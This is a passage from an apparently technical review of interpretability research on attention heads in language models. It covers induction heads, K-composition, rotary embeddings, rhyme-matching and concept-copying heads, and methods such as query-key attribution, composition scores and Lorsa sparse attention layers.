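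Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) build this competition into their method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split the stream into pieces, each of which is what one earlier component wrote in one of several directions that the head reads. They estimate how much removing each piece would change the attention weight after the softmax, with all the competing positions included. They remove the most important piece, recompute the attention, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece that raises all scores equally gets no credit, however large it is.

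Their graphs are much smaller than those of an earlier method that approximated attention linearly. For the task with "John and Mary", the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Some of the reduction comes from a more precise choice of pieces rather than from the softmax. The researchers evaluated their method on that task and two others, none of which tests induction. The procedure would allow someone with access to the model to apply the same test to feature pairs in "Aunt Sally".

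### Position and rotary embeddings

Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary embeddings. A model that uses these embeddings turns each query and key by angles proportional to its position. With $p_q$ and $p_k$ for the two positions, the score becomes

$$x_q^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, R_{p_k - p_q}\, W_K\, x_k$$

where $R$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. The strength of the match between two features now depends on this distance too. One can still expand the score for a particular text, but the result for a pair no longer holds for other distances.

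The rotation acts on pairs of numbers, each pair at its own speed. If the query and key line up at distance zero, the match at other distances is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. At 1 radian per position, the match falls to 0.54 times its distance-zero value one position away and −0.15 times that value eight positions away, which is roughly the distance from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". At 0.01 radians per position, it is still above 0.99 times that value eight positions away. Slow rotation therefore suits a head that matches content, as an induction head does, while fast rotation can help a head pick out a precise offset.

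Models do use this. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* finds that Google's Gemma 7B learned robust positional attention patterns from its rotary embeddings. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* studies heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, and treats the previous-token step of induction as the case where that number is one. If a previous-token head in a model with rotary embeddings works mostly by rotation, a list of pairs such as "first name" with "title preceding name" could leave out the main reason the head attends where it does. The Haiku paper doesn't say whether Haiku uses rotary embeddings, so this is only a possible flaw in the result.

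There is a way to keep one fixed matrix per head. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a note that explains part of the method of Franco and colleagues, moves the rotation into the stream. For position $p$, define

$$M_p = W_Q^{+} R_p W_Q$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the query matrix, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Then $W_Q M_p\, x = R_p W_Q\, x$, so applying the ordinary query matrix to the transformed stream gives the rotated query. The same construction works for keys. It requires that no dimension of the query or key be redundant and that the pseudoinverse be numerically stable, which the note reports to be true of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

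This makes the mathematics tidier but doesn't make a feature's role independent of position. The head's matrix is now fixed, but the direction for "last token was Aunt" changes with where the feature is active, so researchers would still have to report the distance at which they measured a match.

Another approach is to separate a head's average behaviour from its response to particular features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. The interaction between the average query and the average key shows whether the head attends more to recent tokens in general. The interaction between the average query and a specific key shows which tokens attract attention whatever the current token is, such as the names in Haiku. The rest comes from interactions between specific features, which the paper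 finds to be quite sparse. For the heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt", the same separation could show how much of their score comes from position and how much from titles and names.

### What the error terms may hide

Kamath and colleagues say that the "first name" and "title preceding name" pairs explain most of the score for the heads that mark "Sally". They give no such estimate in the text for the heads that later attend to "Sally". The intervention shows that "name of aunt/uncle" matters for these later heads, but an exact match on "Aunt" could still be among the errors.

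Errors can also stop a trace altogether. In the multiple-choice question, which asks when the Second World War ended, the researchers found that the model attends to the right option through a "correct answer" feature. They could not trace how the model produces that feature at "1945" because error terms obscured the input from the other positions.

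## Induction that matches on meaning or sound

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that attended back to "Sally" seemed to select the name of an aunt or uncle, which is a looser test than selecting whatever followed "Aunt". Luger and colleagues used their HeadVis tool to examine heads in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a wide range of ordinary text. They found more loose matching, with induction heads that match words by sound, meaning or place in a list.

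### Scoring induction on ordinary text

Luger's group computes each head's induction score on ordinary text, rather than on the repeated strings of random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used. The score is the head's average attention to the token that should come next by literal induction.

Scores from ordinary text are harder to interpret, because a low score doesn't rule out induction. In a random string repeated once, each token usually has one earlier occurrence, so a perfect head can score close to 1. In a page of prose, "the" may already have occurred 20 times. Attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight on the 20 tokens that followed it can't exceed 0.05.

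A high score doesn't show that a head compares tokens, either. A repeated word usually keeps its sound and meaning, so a head that matches on meaning will often attend in the same way when the exact token repeats. The score also leaves out attention to loose matches, as Luger and colleagues point out. They use the score to find candidate heads, then read the texts on which each head attends most strongly.

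The paper reports that induction heads occur throughout Haiku's layers. The early ones often copy literally, while the middle layers have heads that match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation, others a word with its opposite, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". These descriptions come from attention patterns. The paper describes the features that the head compares only for rhyme.

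### "Gleam" and "dream"

In this example, a line ends in "dream", and at the later word "gleam" the head attends to the line break after "dream". Literal induction would have no match here, because "gleam" has not occurred before. The same head also performs literal induction. At the end of "I'm", it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

The tokenizer splits "gleam" into two tokens. Luger's group applied query-key attribution to the attention from the second of them, using features from a crosscoder with 10 million features. They also split the head's output into pairs of features, one that it reads at the line break and one that it writes at "gleam". The top pairs line up with those of literal induction:

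| | Literal induction | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Query | current token is X | "ea" sound at line end |
| Key | token after X | line break after an "ee" sound |
| Read from the attended position | current token is Y | current token is a line break |
| Written to the output | say Y | say a line break |

The last two rows describe the same operation in both columns. Once the head attends to the line break, it copies the line break just as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues conclude that this head differs from a literal one only in its query-key circuit, which matches on a sound instead of a token.

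This head acts after "gleam" has appeared, so it doesn't choose the rhyming word. It makes a line break more likely because the last line with this sound ended right after it. The query feature's label is puzzling because the model processes text from left to right, and at "gleam" the line break isn't yet in its input. If the label is right, the feature must depend on a prediction from the earlier text, such as the rhyme scheme. Earlier parts of the model may then have already detected the rhyme, and the head may only strengthen an existing prediction.

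Other heads handle sound differently. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, prompts asking for words that rhyme with a given word. They swapped each head's output between prompts about different words, such as "clean" and "track". One head in layer 12 shifted the model's preference between rhymes for the two words by 0.48 of the full difference, and the next most important component shifted it by 0.19. This head attends to the given word and writes a vector that promotes similar-sounding tokens. Because the sound information is in the head's output, the conclusion about the query-key circuit applies to the Haiku head and not to rhyme in general.

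Steering experiments also provide causal evidence that models use information about sound near the end of a line. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over lines from one rhyme family, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token, either a line's last word or the line break after it. Across 23 open models, this could change the rhyme of the next line. The Haiku key feature is active at such a line break, but the experiments don't show that an induction head reads the information there.

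### Several marks from one head

An ordinary previous-token head could supply the key feature in the rhyme example. Chris Olah's note for Anthropic describes such a head as turning each feature X into prev(X). The note does not restrict X to token identity, so X could be any property that the model detects at a position, including the sound of a word.

The output-value circuit is linear, so it acts on every feature at the attended position. Leaving out bias and error, a head that attends from the line break to "dream" writes

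$$W_O W_V\, x_{\text{dream}} = \sum_i f_i\, W_O W_V\, d_i$$

scaled by its attention weight. If one feature at "dream" represents the word and another its vowel, the head can write "after dream" and "after an 'ee' sound" together. It has a limited number of dimensions, so it can't carry everything. But a feature such as "last token was Aunt" is then one member of a wider class, features about what came just before, which may describe a token, a sound or a type of word.

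The later head's weights determine which of these marks affect where it attends. As a made-up example, suppose both marks at the line break have an activation of 3, and the features for a later word's identity and sound each have an activation of 4.

| Head | Strength of token match | Strength of sound match | Score from "gleam" | Score from a second "dream" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
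| Loose | 0.1 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

Both heads give the line break the same score when attending from a second "dream" but different scores when attending from "gleam", so literal repeats alone can't distinguish them. The loose head in this example still matches slightly on the token itself, and the Haiku head's attention pattern suggests a similar mixture.

A previous-token head in an early layer can pass on information about a word's sound only if that information is already in the residual stream. In Llama, the token embeddings contain it. McLaughlin's group trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover a word's speech sounds from its embedding. The probe was right for about 96 per cent of single-token words, against 42 per cent for a probe trained on random embeddings. Even a first-layer head in Llama could therefore move information about the preceding word's sound.

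Luger and colleagues don't report which component wrote "line break after an 'ee' sound" in Haiku. It's also possible that a head wrote only "after dream" and an MLP layer then converted that into the sound, as may have happened with "name of aunt/uncle".

### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

The researchers did trace what writes a key feature for a different head, which doesn't perform induction. This head tends to attend from a place name to something that doesn't belong with it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

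In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and had written the Zambian features at "a".

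This is also K-composition. In the usual account of induction, the earlier head attends to the previous token. Here it attends to a related word elsewhere in the text and writes information about a country. In both cases, the later head responds to information that cannot be read from the token at the key position alone.

Luger's group then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and with the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27. In log-odds, the attention fell by about 4.3 with "Zambia" and by 2.9 with the median country. By this measure, about two thirds of the drop comes from removing "Ivory Coast" and a third from using "Zambia" in particular.

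The replacement also changes the query, whereas K-composition concerns the key. Removing the Zambian features from the key at "a" or switching off the earlier head would test for K-composition, but the paper reports neither experiment.

### Copying whole words

Experiments on attention heads give stronger causal evidence that models have more than one kind of induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and separated heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

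Their test uses words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing".

1. They place the word after a string of random tokens, and repeat the string up to the first token of the word.
2. They record a head's output at the last random token of the repeat, where "w" should come next.
3. They insert this output at the same position in a prompt whose first half contains other tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
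4. One position later, at "w", they measure whether "ax" has become more likely.

A head that helps predict "ax" probably carries information about the whole word, because copying "w" alone would not help. The test for token-copying heads replaces the word with random tokens and measures the effect on the next token only.

The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked highly on both. In Llama-2-7b, token-copying heads mostly attended to the next token to copy, while concept-copying heads attended to the last token of the next word, such as "ane" in "windowpane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

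The researchers then replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages. Without the concept-copying heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Without the token-copying heads, it could still do these semantic tasks but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, turning "in many cases" into "many times". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models.

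These heads can also copy a word's meaning rather than the exact token. Feucht's group took the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The rhyme example was unlikely to reveal this kind of copying, because a line break has little meaning beyond the token itself.

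In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found support for the division between meaning and surface form. They passed Llama-2-7b's activations through the weights of concept-copying heads and tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest neighbour was correct 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the raw activations. The weights of token-copying heads instead brought out relations of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. So one position can hold several kinds of information about a word, and different heads can read different kinds.

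Feucht and colleagues found concept-copying heads mainly in early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more often late. In Haiku, by contrast, the early heads were the literal ones. However, the studies used different models and measures. Luger's group looked at where heads attend, while Feucht's group measured how heads affect predictions, and heads near the output may affect the next token more directly.

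The dual-route study doesn't examine what the keys contain, and its concept-copying heads are hard to explain with a simple "after X" feature. If X is the random token before "waxwing", that feature should be active at "w", but a concept-copying head attends to "wing", two positions later. The key at "wing" might contain a feature such as "the word ending here came after X", which would identify the token before the whole word rather than the token one position back. The match could also use positional information in the query. Query-key attribution on these heads would help distinguish these two explanations.

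### Choosing between earlier occurrences

Induction heads also differ in which earlier occurrence they attend to most. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. One head attended mostly to the last repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads gave it almost no attention.

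The pair "current token is X" and "after X" can't explain these differences, because it adds the same amount at every position that follows X. Position could explain a preference for the first or last repetition. Ignoring the scrambled phrase requires more context, because it contains the same words in a different order.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. They used blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c" and "c b a". After "b", the right prediction is "c" in the first block and "a" in the second. In every model they tested, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token from the right kind of block, while those in earlier layers did not.

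They then switched off head 13.4 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which always attends to the previous token, and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. In the simplest two-head account, the induction head should no longer be able to find tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. It still attended mainly to those tokens, but almost completely lost its preference for the correct block.

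Preceding-token features may explain this. By layer 13, the stream at "b" may already contain "after a", written by an earlier head. Head 13.4 could copy this forward one token and write "two after a" at "c". Olah's note allows for such "previous of previous" features. Without head 13.4, the induction head would lose "two after a" but keep "after b", which another head had written. Saanum and colleagues also propose that chains of previous-token heads pass context forward, but they did not examine features. They switched the head off for the whole sequence, which affects both queries and keys, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two lost the context.

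A longer chain of marks would not explain all of their results. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends in "San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one treated both cities about equally. The second mention of the Alamo is several words before the final "San", and the word directly before that "San", "liked", did not appear before either city earlier. Some component must bring information about the Alamo to the final "San", perhaps as the earlier head in Haiku brought information about Zambia to "a".

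### Explanation or restatement

Saanum's group identified a head that the match depends on, but not the information that the match uses. Luger's group found information that the match may use to rhyme, but they report no experiment that removes the sound feature from the key or replaces "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme, so they did not show that the match depends on it.

Without such a test, the account of the rhyme comes close to restating the attention pattern. The labels come from where features are active, so we would expect a feature labelled "line break after an 'ee' sound" to be active at the line break after "dream". If the labels are right, the key feature should also be active at the line break after "stream" and inactive at the one after "night", and subtracting it should move the head's attention away from the line break while leaving most of its literal matches intact.

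Another result in the HeadVis paper shows why these tests matter. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three more digits, and one early head attends from the digits back to the "1". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the digits, so they were consistent with a rule covering all thousand years. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

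Rhyme could have similar exceptions. A poem also has many line breaks that compete for the head's attention, and Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one pair of positions at a time.

Other researchers can now look for such heads in open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models' internals, offers HeadVis for 37 models and lets users search for heads by induction score. Repeating the feature analysis is harder because the code released by Luger and colleagues requires users to supply a trained sparse dictionary. Lin and Chanin also list 14 new sparse autoencoders, but each covers only one layer of one model.

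## Finding the matching directions from weights and attention scores

The rhyme features in Haiku came from a dictionary trained to reconstruct whole activations, but a single head doesn't use most of that information. In GPT-2 Small, a head's key matrix discards 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The softmax then makes differences between low scores almost irrelevant. If the highest score is 10, changing another position's score from −2 to −6 has almost no effect on the attention pattern.

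Several methods therefore look only for directions that change where a head attends. One group tested its method on a previous-token head and an induction head, and found no distinct channel between them. The other methods have mostly been used on names, categories and lists.

### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey worked in two stages on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. Their dictionaries needed far fewer features than dictionaries trained to reconstruct keys and queries.

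First they trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, one for queries and one for keys. Both read the residual stream, and together they produce an attention pattern for each of the layer's twelve heads. Training mainly penalizes differences between these patterns and the real ones. A second penalty keeps the reconstructed queries and keys close to the originals, because otherwise the dictionaries could rotate both in the same way without changing the attention scores. Each dictionary has 14 to 20 active features at a typical position.

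In the second stage they listed every combination of query feature, key feature and head, about 69 million per layer, and trained a mask to delete combinations that the attention pattern doesn't depend on. The mask removed over 99.9 per cent of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 in each layer.

Their worked examples concern name-moving heads in layer 10, not induction heads. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 had the same top pair of features, although the first copies names and the second suppresses them, so the pair explains only why they attend to names. The trained layers also include head 2.2, the main source of the "preceded by Web" features, and head 6.9, which Ge and colleagues named as an induction head. Someone with the trained dictionaries could look up which pairs survived for these two heads.

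Those pairs probably wouldn't form a complete list of tokens. On average, roughly 2,100 to 4,300 pairs survive per head, but one head would need about 50,000 to have a separate pair for every token in the vocabulary. Between 80 and 95 per cent of the features also died, leaving 120 to 480 live ones in each dictionary. If head 6.9 can match any token using these features, it must use combinations of them, as Farrell suggested for "I follow X" features. The mask may also have deleted matches on rare tokens, because those matches barely affect the average loss on ordinary text.

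Wynroe and Sharkey also found a query feature that is active on a large share of tokens and pairs strongly with a key feature for the first token of the text. Based on this pair, they suggested that heads may attend to the first token by default because some query features switch the head off. An induction head's default could also work this way, not only through a constant bias.

### The connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5

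Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for connections between heads in the weights alone. They began with a composition score from Elhage and colleagues, which measures how much of what one head writes a later head can read:

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ is the earlier head's output-value circuit, and for K-composition $W_2$ is the later head's $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. In GPT-2 Small the score was too noisy to use, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

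Merullo and colleagues split each matrix with a singular value decomposition, which expresses it as a sum of simple parts, and scored every part separately. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output-value circuit has 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

This worked well in the task with "John and Mary", where several heads send a signal that affects which name the name-copying head 9.9 avoids. One part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting the best-scoring part from a single head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent. Scaling one part of head 8.10 up or down was enough to change which name head 9.9 avoided. The signal seems to mean "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name", whatever the names are.

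The researchers then tried the connection from head 4.11, a previous-token head, to head 5.5, an induction head. None of the parts stood out. They reported narrow channels for queries and values but not for keys, and focused on the first two.

This null result is weaker evidence against K-composition than it may seem. For one part of a head, writing along a direction $w$ of length one, the score simplifies to

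$$\frac{\lVert M w \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert_F}, \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

Suppose for simplicity that $M$ stretches all 64 directions it reads by the same factor. Any part written entirely within those directions then scores 1/8, or 0.125, while a random direction in the stream scores about 0.036. If head 4.11 wrote all 64 parts exactly where head 5.5 reads, the connection would be as good as possible, but every part would score 0.125 and none would be an outlier. A search for outliers therefore finds narrow channels but can miss a wide one. Comparing the average score of head 4.11 with the averages of heads unrelated to induction would be more informative.

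Another possible reason is that the layer 4 MLP, which comes between the two heads, could re-encode the mark. A direct product of the heads' weights doesn't include that step. Head 5.5 might also get its mark mostly from another head, such as 2.2. It might rely partly on position, too, through its query.

The scores for queries and keys don't work directly in models with rotary embeddings, but those for values do. In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues found an induction head, also numbered 4.11, that feeds strongly into a single part of a later head. This connection carries what the induction head copied, so it doesn't help explain how that head found its match.

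### How many dimensions a match needs

Lee and colleagues, whose artificial heads compared two properties separately, also applied their method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. It isolates one property at a time:

1. Take a query and two keys, one that matches the query on the chosen property and one that doesn't, with everything else as similar as possible.
2. Multiply every number in the query by every number in each key, and average these tables of products over many examples, separately for matching and non-matching keys.
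3. Subtract the non-matching average from the matching one. The difference is called a contrastive covariance.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, and count how many directions account for 99 per cent of the squared size.

The case closest to induction uses texts that place nine objects in lettered boxes, such as jam in box Z, and then ask which box holds the jam. Some heads attend from the end of the question to "Z". The key at "Z" must therefore carry information about which object is in that box. An earlier component presumably moved this information there. Lee and colleagues found that these heads match on both the object's place in the list and the object itself. Swapping either one between two keys moved part of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

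| What the match or signal represents | Dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| whether to avoid the first or second name | 1 per head | Merullo and colleagues |
| whether a token is a repeat | 2 | Merullo and colleagues |
| a category, such as fruit | 1 per category | Lee and colleagues |
| an object's place in a list | 2 or 3 | Lee and colleagues |
| which object it is | 9 or 10 | Lee and colleagues |

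The identity of an object takes the most dimensions by far, and an induction head may need even more because it has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. As a rough calculation, suppose each token has a random direction and an exact match adds 12 points to the score. Among 1,000 other tokens, the one whose direction is closest to the right one would typically have a cosine of about 0.82 with it in 10 dimensions and about 0.38 in 64, giving scores of about 9.8 and 4.5. If that were the only other token present, the right token would get about 90 per cent of the attention in 10 dimensions and over 99.9 per cent in 64.

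Real models don't choose directions at random, and they could place tokens close together if those tokens rarely compete. Narrow channels also run out of room in practice. When Merullo and colleagues used three dimensions to point head 9.9 at items in a list, the regions for individual items began to break up at around nine or ten items. The channel for the preceding token therefore probably has more than one or two dimensions, which makes the missing outlier between heads 4.11 and 5.5 less surprising.

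Lee and colleagues do not apply their method to induction heads in these experiments, but adapting it would be straightforward. The matching key would be at a token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the other key at a token that follows something else. A random string repeated once would be a poor choice of text because every token recurs at the same distance, so a match on position would look like a match on the token. Varying the distances would separate the two kinds of match, which would help distinguish K-composition from the route through the query. The method requires researchers to choose the property in advance, which is a serious limitation for exploring unknown heads but a small one here.

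### Signals for one text and scores for all texts

ACC++, a method by Franco and colleagues, doesn't require choosing a property in advance. It removes pieces of the residual stream until an attention weight falls below a threshold. Each piece is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one direction from a singular value decomposition of the later head's $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Head 5.5 of GPT-2 Small has 66 earlier components (60 heads, 5 MLP layers and the embedding) and 64 directions, which gives about 4,200 candidate pieces on each of the query and key sides. The pieces that the method removes are called signals.

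Most signals used a single direction. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal from the token pairs where it was strongest. To count as interpretable, a signal only needed a description that fit strong examples more reliably than random ones. By this criterion, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. They present this test as a way to separate signal from noise rather than a measure of how good the descriptions are.

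In the name task, when the right name came second, four heads wrote a signal at that name. The signal was described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 matched it with the same signal at the end of the text. Kissane and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar features for names after "and", so two quite different methods recovered similar information about what came before a name.

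The three evaluation tasks don't test induction, and its signals might look different from the ones in those tasks. A head has only 64 directions, all at right angles to each other, so it can't give each of the 50,257 tokens its own direction. The mark "after lamp" would probably be spread over many of them. The method might then return a dozen small signals with vague descriptions, where a good dictionary would return one feature. If it returned a single signal labelled "after lamp", that would suggest the head treats common tokens specially.

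Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, combined ordinary SAE features with the weights of the next attention layer. They passed every feature's direction through a head's query and key matrices, took the dot product for every query-key pair, and applied a softmax to each query feature's row of scores. They flagged query features with over 95 per cent of this simulated attention on their top ten keys, and key features that received strong attention from several queries.

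The flags were tested by deleting features on texts where those features were active. Across the layers tested, deleting a flagged query feature typically changed the attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a comparable feature without the flag. For key features, the ratio was 9 to 37. These ratios are large partly because deleting the comparison features had very little effect, but they show that weights can identify features that affect attention.

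The same table could be used to test for induction across the whole dictionary. In an induction head, the best key for "current token is lamp" should be "after lamp", and the same pattern should hold for the other tokens in the table. This would be a feature-level version of the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues ran on a small model. The study doesn't single out induction heads or make this comparison. Its score also leaves out the rotation that Gemma-2, one of the model families studied, applies to queries and keys. The score only covers heads in the layer right after the SAE, so an induction head several layers later could read the same feature without appearing in the table.

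### Rules that assume one feature does both jobs

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to turn features into explicit rules. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and explained each output feature by features of the stream before the head. Most of their rules have the form "[k] … [q] → output", meaning the output feature activates at q if k appeared earlier. In one first-layer rule, k is "If" and q is "then".

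For each output feature, they picked the 100 key features that most promote it through the head's values, then the 100 query features that best match each key feature. They ranked the resulting 10,000 candidate rules by weights or gradients. About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though less so in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest activations from texts where it was completely inactive.

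The head's attention also makes some rules negative. One feature became active on "com" after "://", but the word "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed it. The paper's figures for the share of features with such a distractor range from over a fourth to a majority, so distractors aren't rare, but exactly how common they are is unclear. A distractor could draw attention away from a preceding-token feature in the same way.

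Friedman and colleagues mention induction heads only as future work, and their procedure would have trouble with one. They start from key features that promote the output and assume that these also attract attention. In "coat lamp river stone lamp", the feature "current token is river" promotes the output, but the feature "after lamp" attracts the attention. The search would begin with the "river" features and would probably discard "after lamp" before checking which queries it matches. They acknowledge this assumption, and a version for induction could choose the features for attention and copying separately.

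Even then, each rule would cover one pair of words, such as "after lamp, copy river". A list of such rules, however long, would not include the general rule for induction, which needs variables so that whatever followed [A] before can follow it again.

### Subspaces and lists of features

A subspace comes closer to such a general rule. Suppose ten of the 64 dimensions in an induction head's keys carry the identity of the preceding token. Each token is then a point in this ten-dimensional space, and the head compares queries with keys in the same way for all of them. The subspace also covers tokens too rare to have their own feature, so we can use it to predict what the head will do with them. It is informative only if it has fewer dimensions than the whole key, since every match lies within all 64.

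But the subspace is unlabelled. It doesn't show which token a point represents, that the head treats "is", "are" and "become" alike, or whether some dimensions encode sound. A dictionary provides these labels and lets researchers remove one match at a time, as Farrell did with "I follow D". Its disadvantage is that even 1,000 correctly labelled pairs don't establish that the head can match a token for which the dictionary has no feature.

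The two descriptions could still be of the same channel. To find out, researchers could take a subspace from contrastive covariances and preceding-token features from a dictionary of the same head's keys, and run four tests:

1. **Overlap.** Measure how much of each preceding-token feature's squared length lies in the subspace. With ten dimensions out of 64, a random direction would have about 16 per cent. The preceding-token features should have nearly all of it, and together they should cover all ten dimensions.

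2. **Deletion.** Remove the whole subspace from the keys, which should stop the head from matching any token. Removing one feature should mostly affect one token. Then remove only the part of each feature that lies outside the subspace, which should do very little.

3. **Exchange.** Swap the subspace part of the keys at "river" and "stone" in the five-token example. From the second "lamp", the head should now attend to "stone". If one recomputes the features from the changed keys, "after lamp" should have moved to "stone" and "after river" to "river".

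4. **Rare tokens.** Repeat the exchange for preceding tokens that have no feature of their own. If the attention moves and a combination of features moves with it, the dictionary does represent those tokens, though not by name. If the attention moves and the features stay the same, the identities of those tokens must be in the error terms.

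## Replacing the attention layer with sparse units

Several groups have tried to replace an attention layer's heads with thousands of small units that ideally do one thing each, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. Some of these units copy a single word by induction, and others mark the preceding token. But researchers have reported tracing a whole induction circuit through these units only in a two-layer model.

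### Attention superposition

These researchers don't use heads as units because of a hypothesis called attention superposition, in which one behaviour can span several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours, much as a feature can span several neurons.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains the reasoning behind an early toy model from Anthropic. The model had to learn rules of the form "if k appeared earlier and the current token is q, predict o". A head's output-value circuit reads only k, so it writes in the same direction whatever q is. If k must lead to a different prediction for each of three current tokens, one head cannot distinguish the cases. Two heads can, because the third rule can use both at once, and their summed outputs point in a third direction.

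It is uncertain whether real language models do this. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected so but had no confirmed example. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads together. A group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that jointly determine where to break a line doesn't qualify, because each of those heads is interpretable alone.

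The other half of the hypothesis, that one head can have several behaviours, has better support. The Haiku head that attends from the last digits of a year to the "1" before them also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one. In the first two cases it attends to the preceding token, but only within years and long words. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can combine behaviours like this without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each result in a separate direction, and later layers can distinguish the results using only this head's output. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers would also need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its results.

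### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced a replacement layer called Lorsa, for Low-Rank Sparse Attention. Each of its units is a very narrow attention head. It reads one direction $w_v$ at earlier positions and writes one direction $w_o$ at the current one. Its activation at position $q$ is a single number,

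$$z_q = \sum_s A_{q,s}\, \left( w_v^{\top} x_s \right)$$

where $A_{q,s}$ is the unit's attention to position $s$. At each position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest activations and adds up their outputs $z_q\, w_o$. He's group trained it to predict the original attention layer's output from that layer's input, using 800 million tokens.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
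| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query-key circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

The researchers wanted the queries and keys to be one-dimensional too, but the error rose sharply when they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. So each unit has a full-sized query-key circuit, which it shares with 63 other units in Pythia and 127 in Llama to save parameters. A group of units that share a circuit is almost an ordinary attention head, except that only a few of its output dimensions are active at a time.

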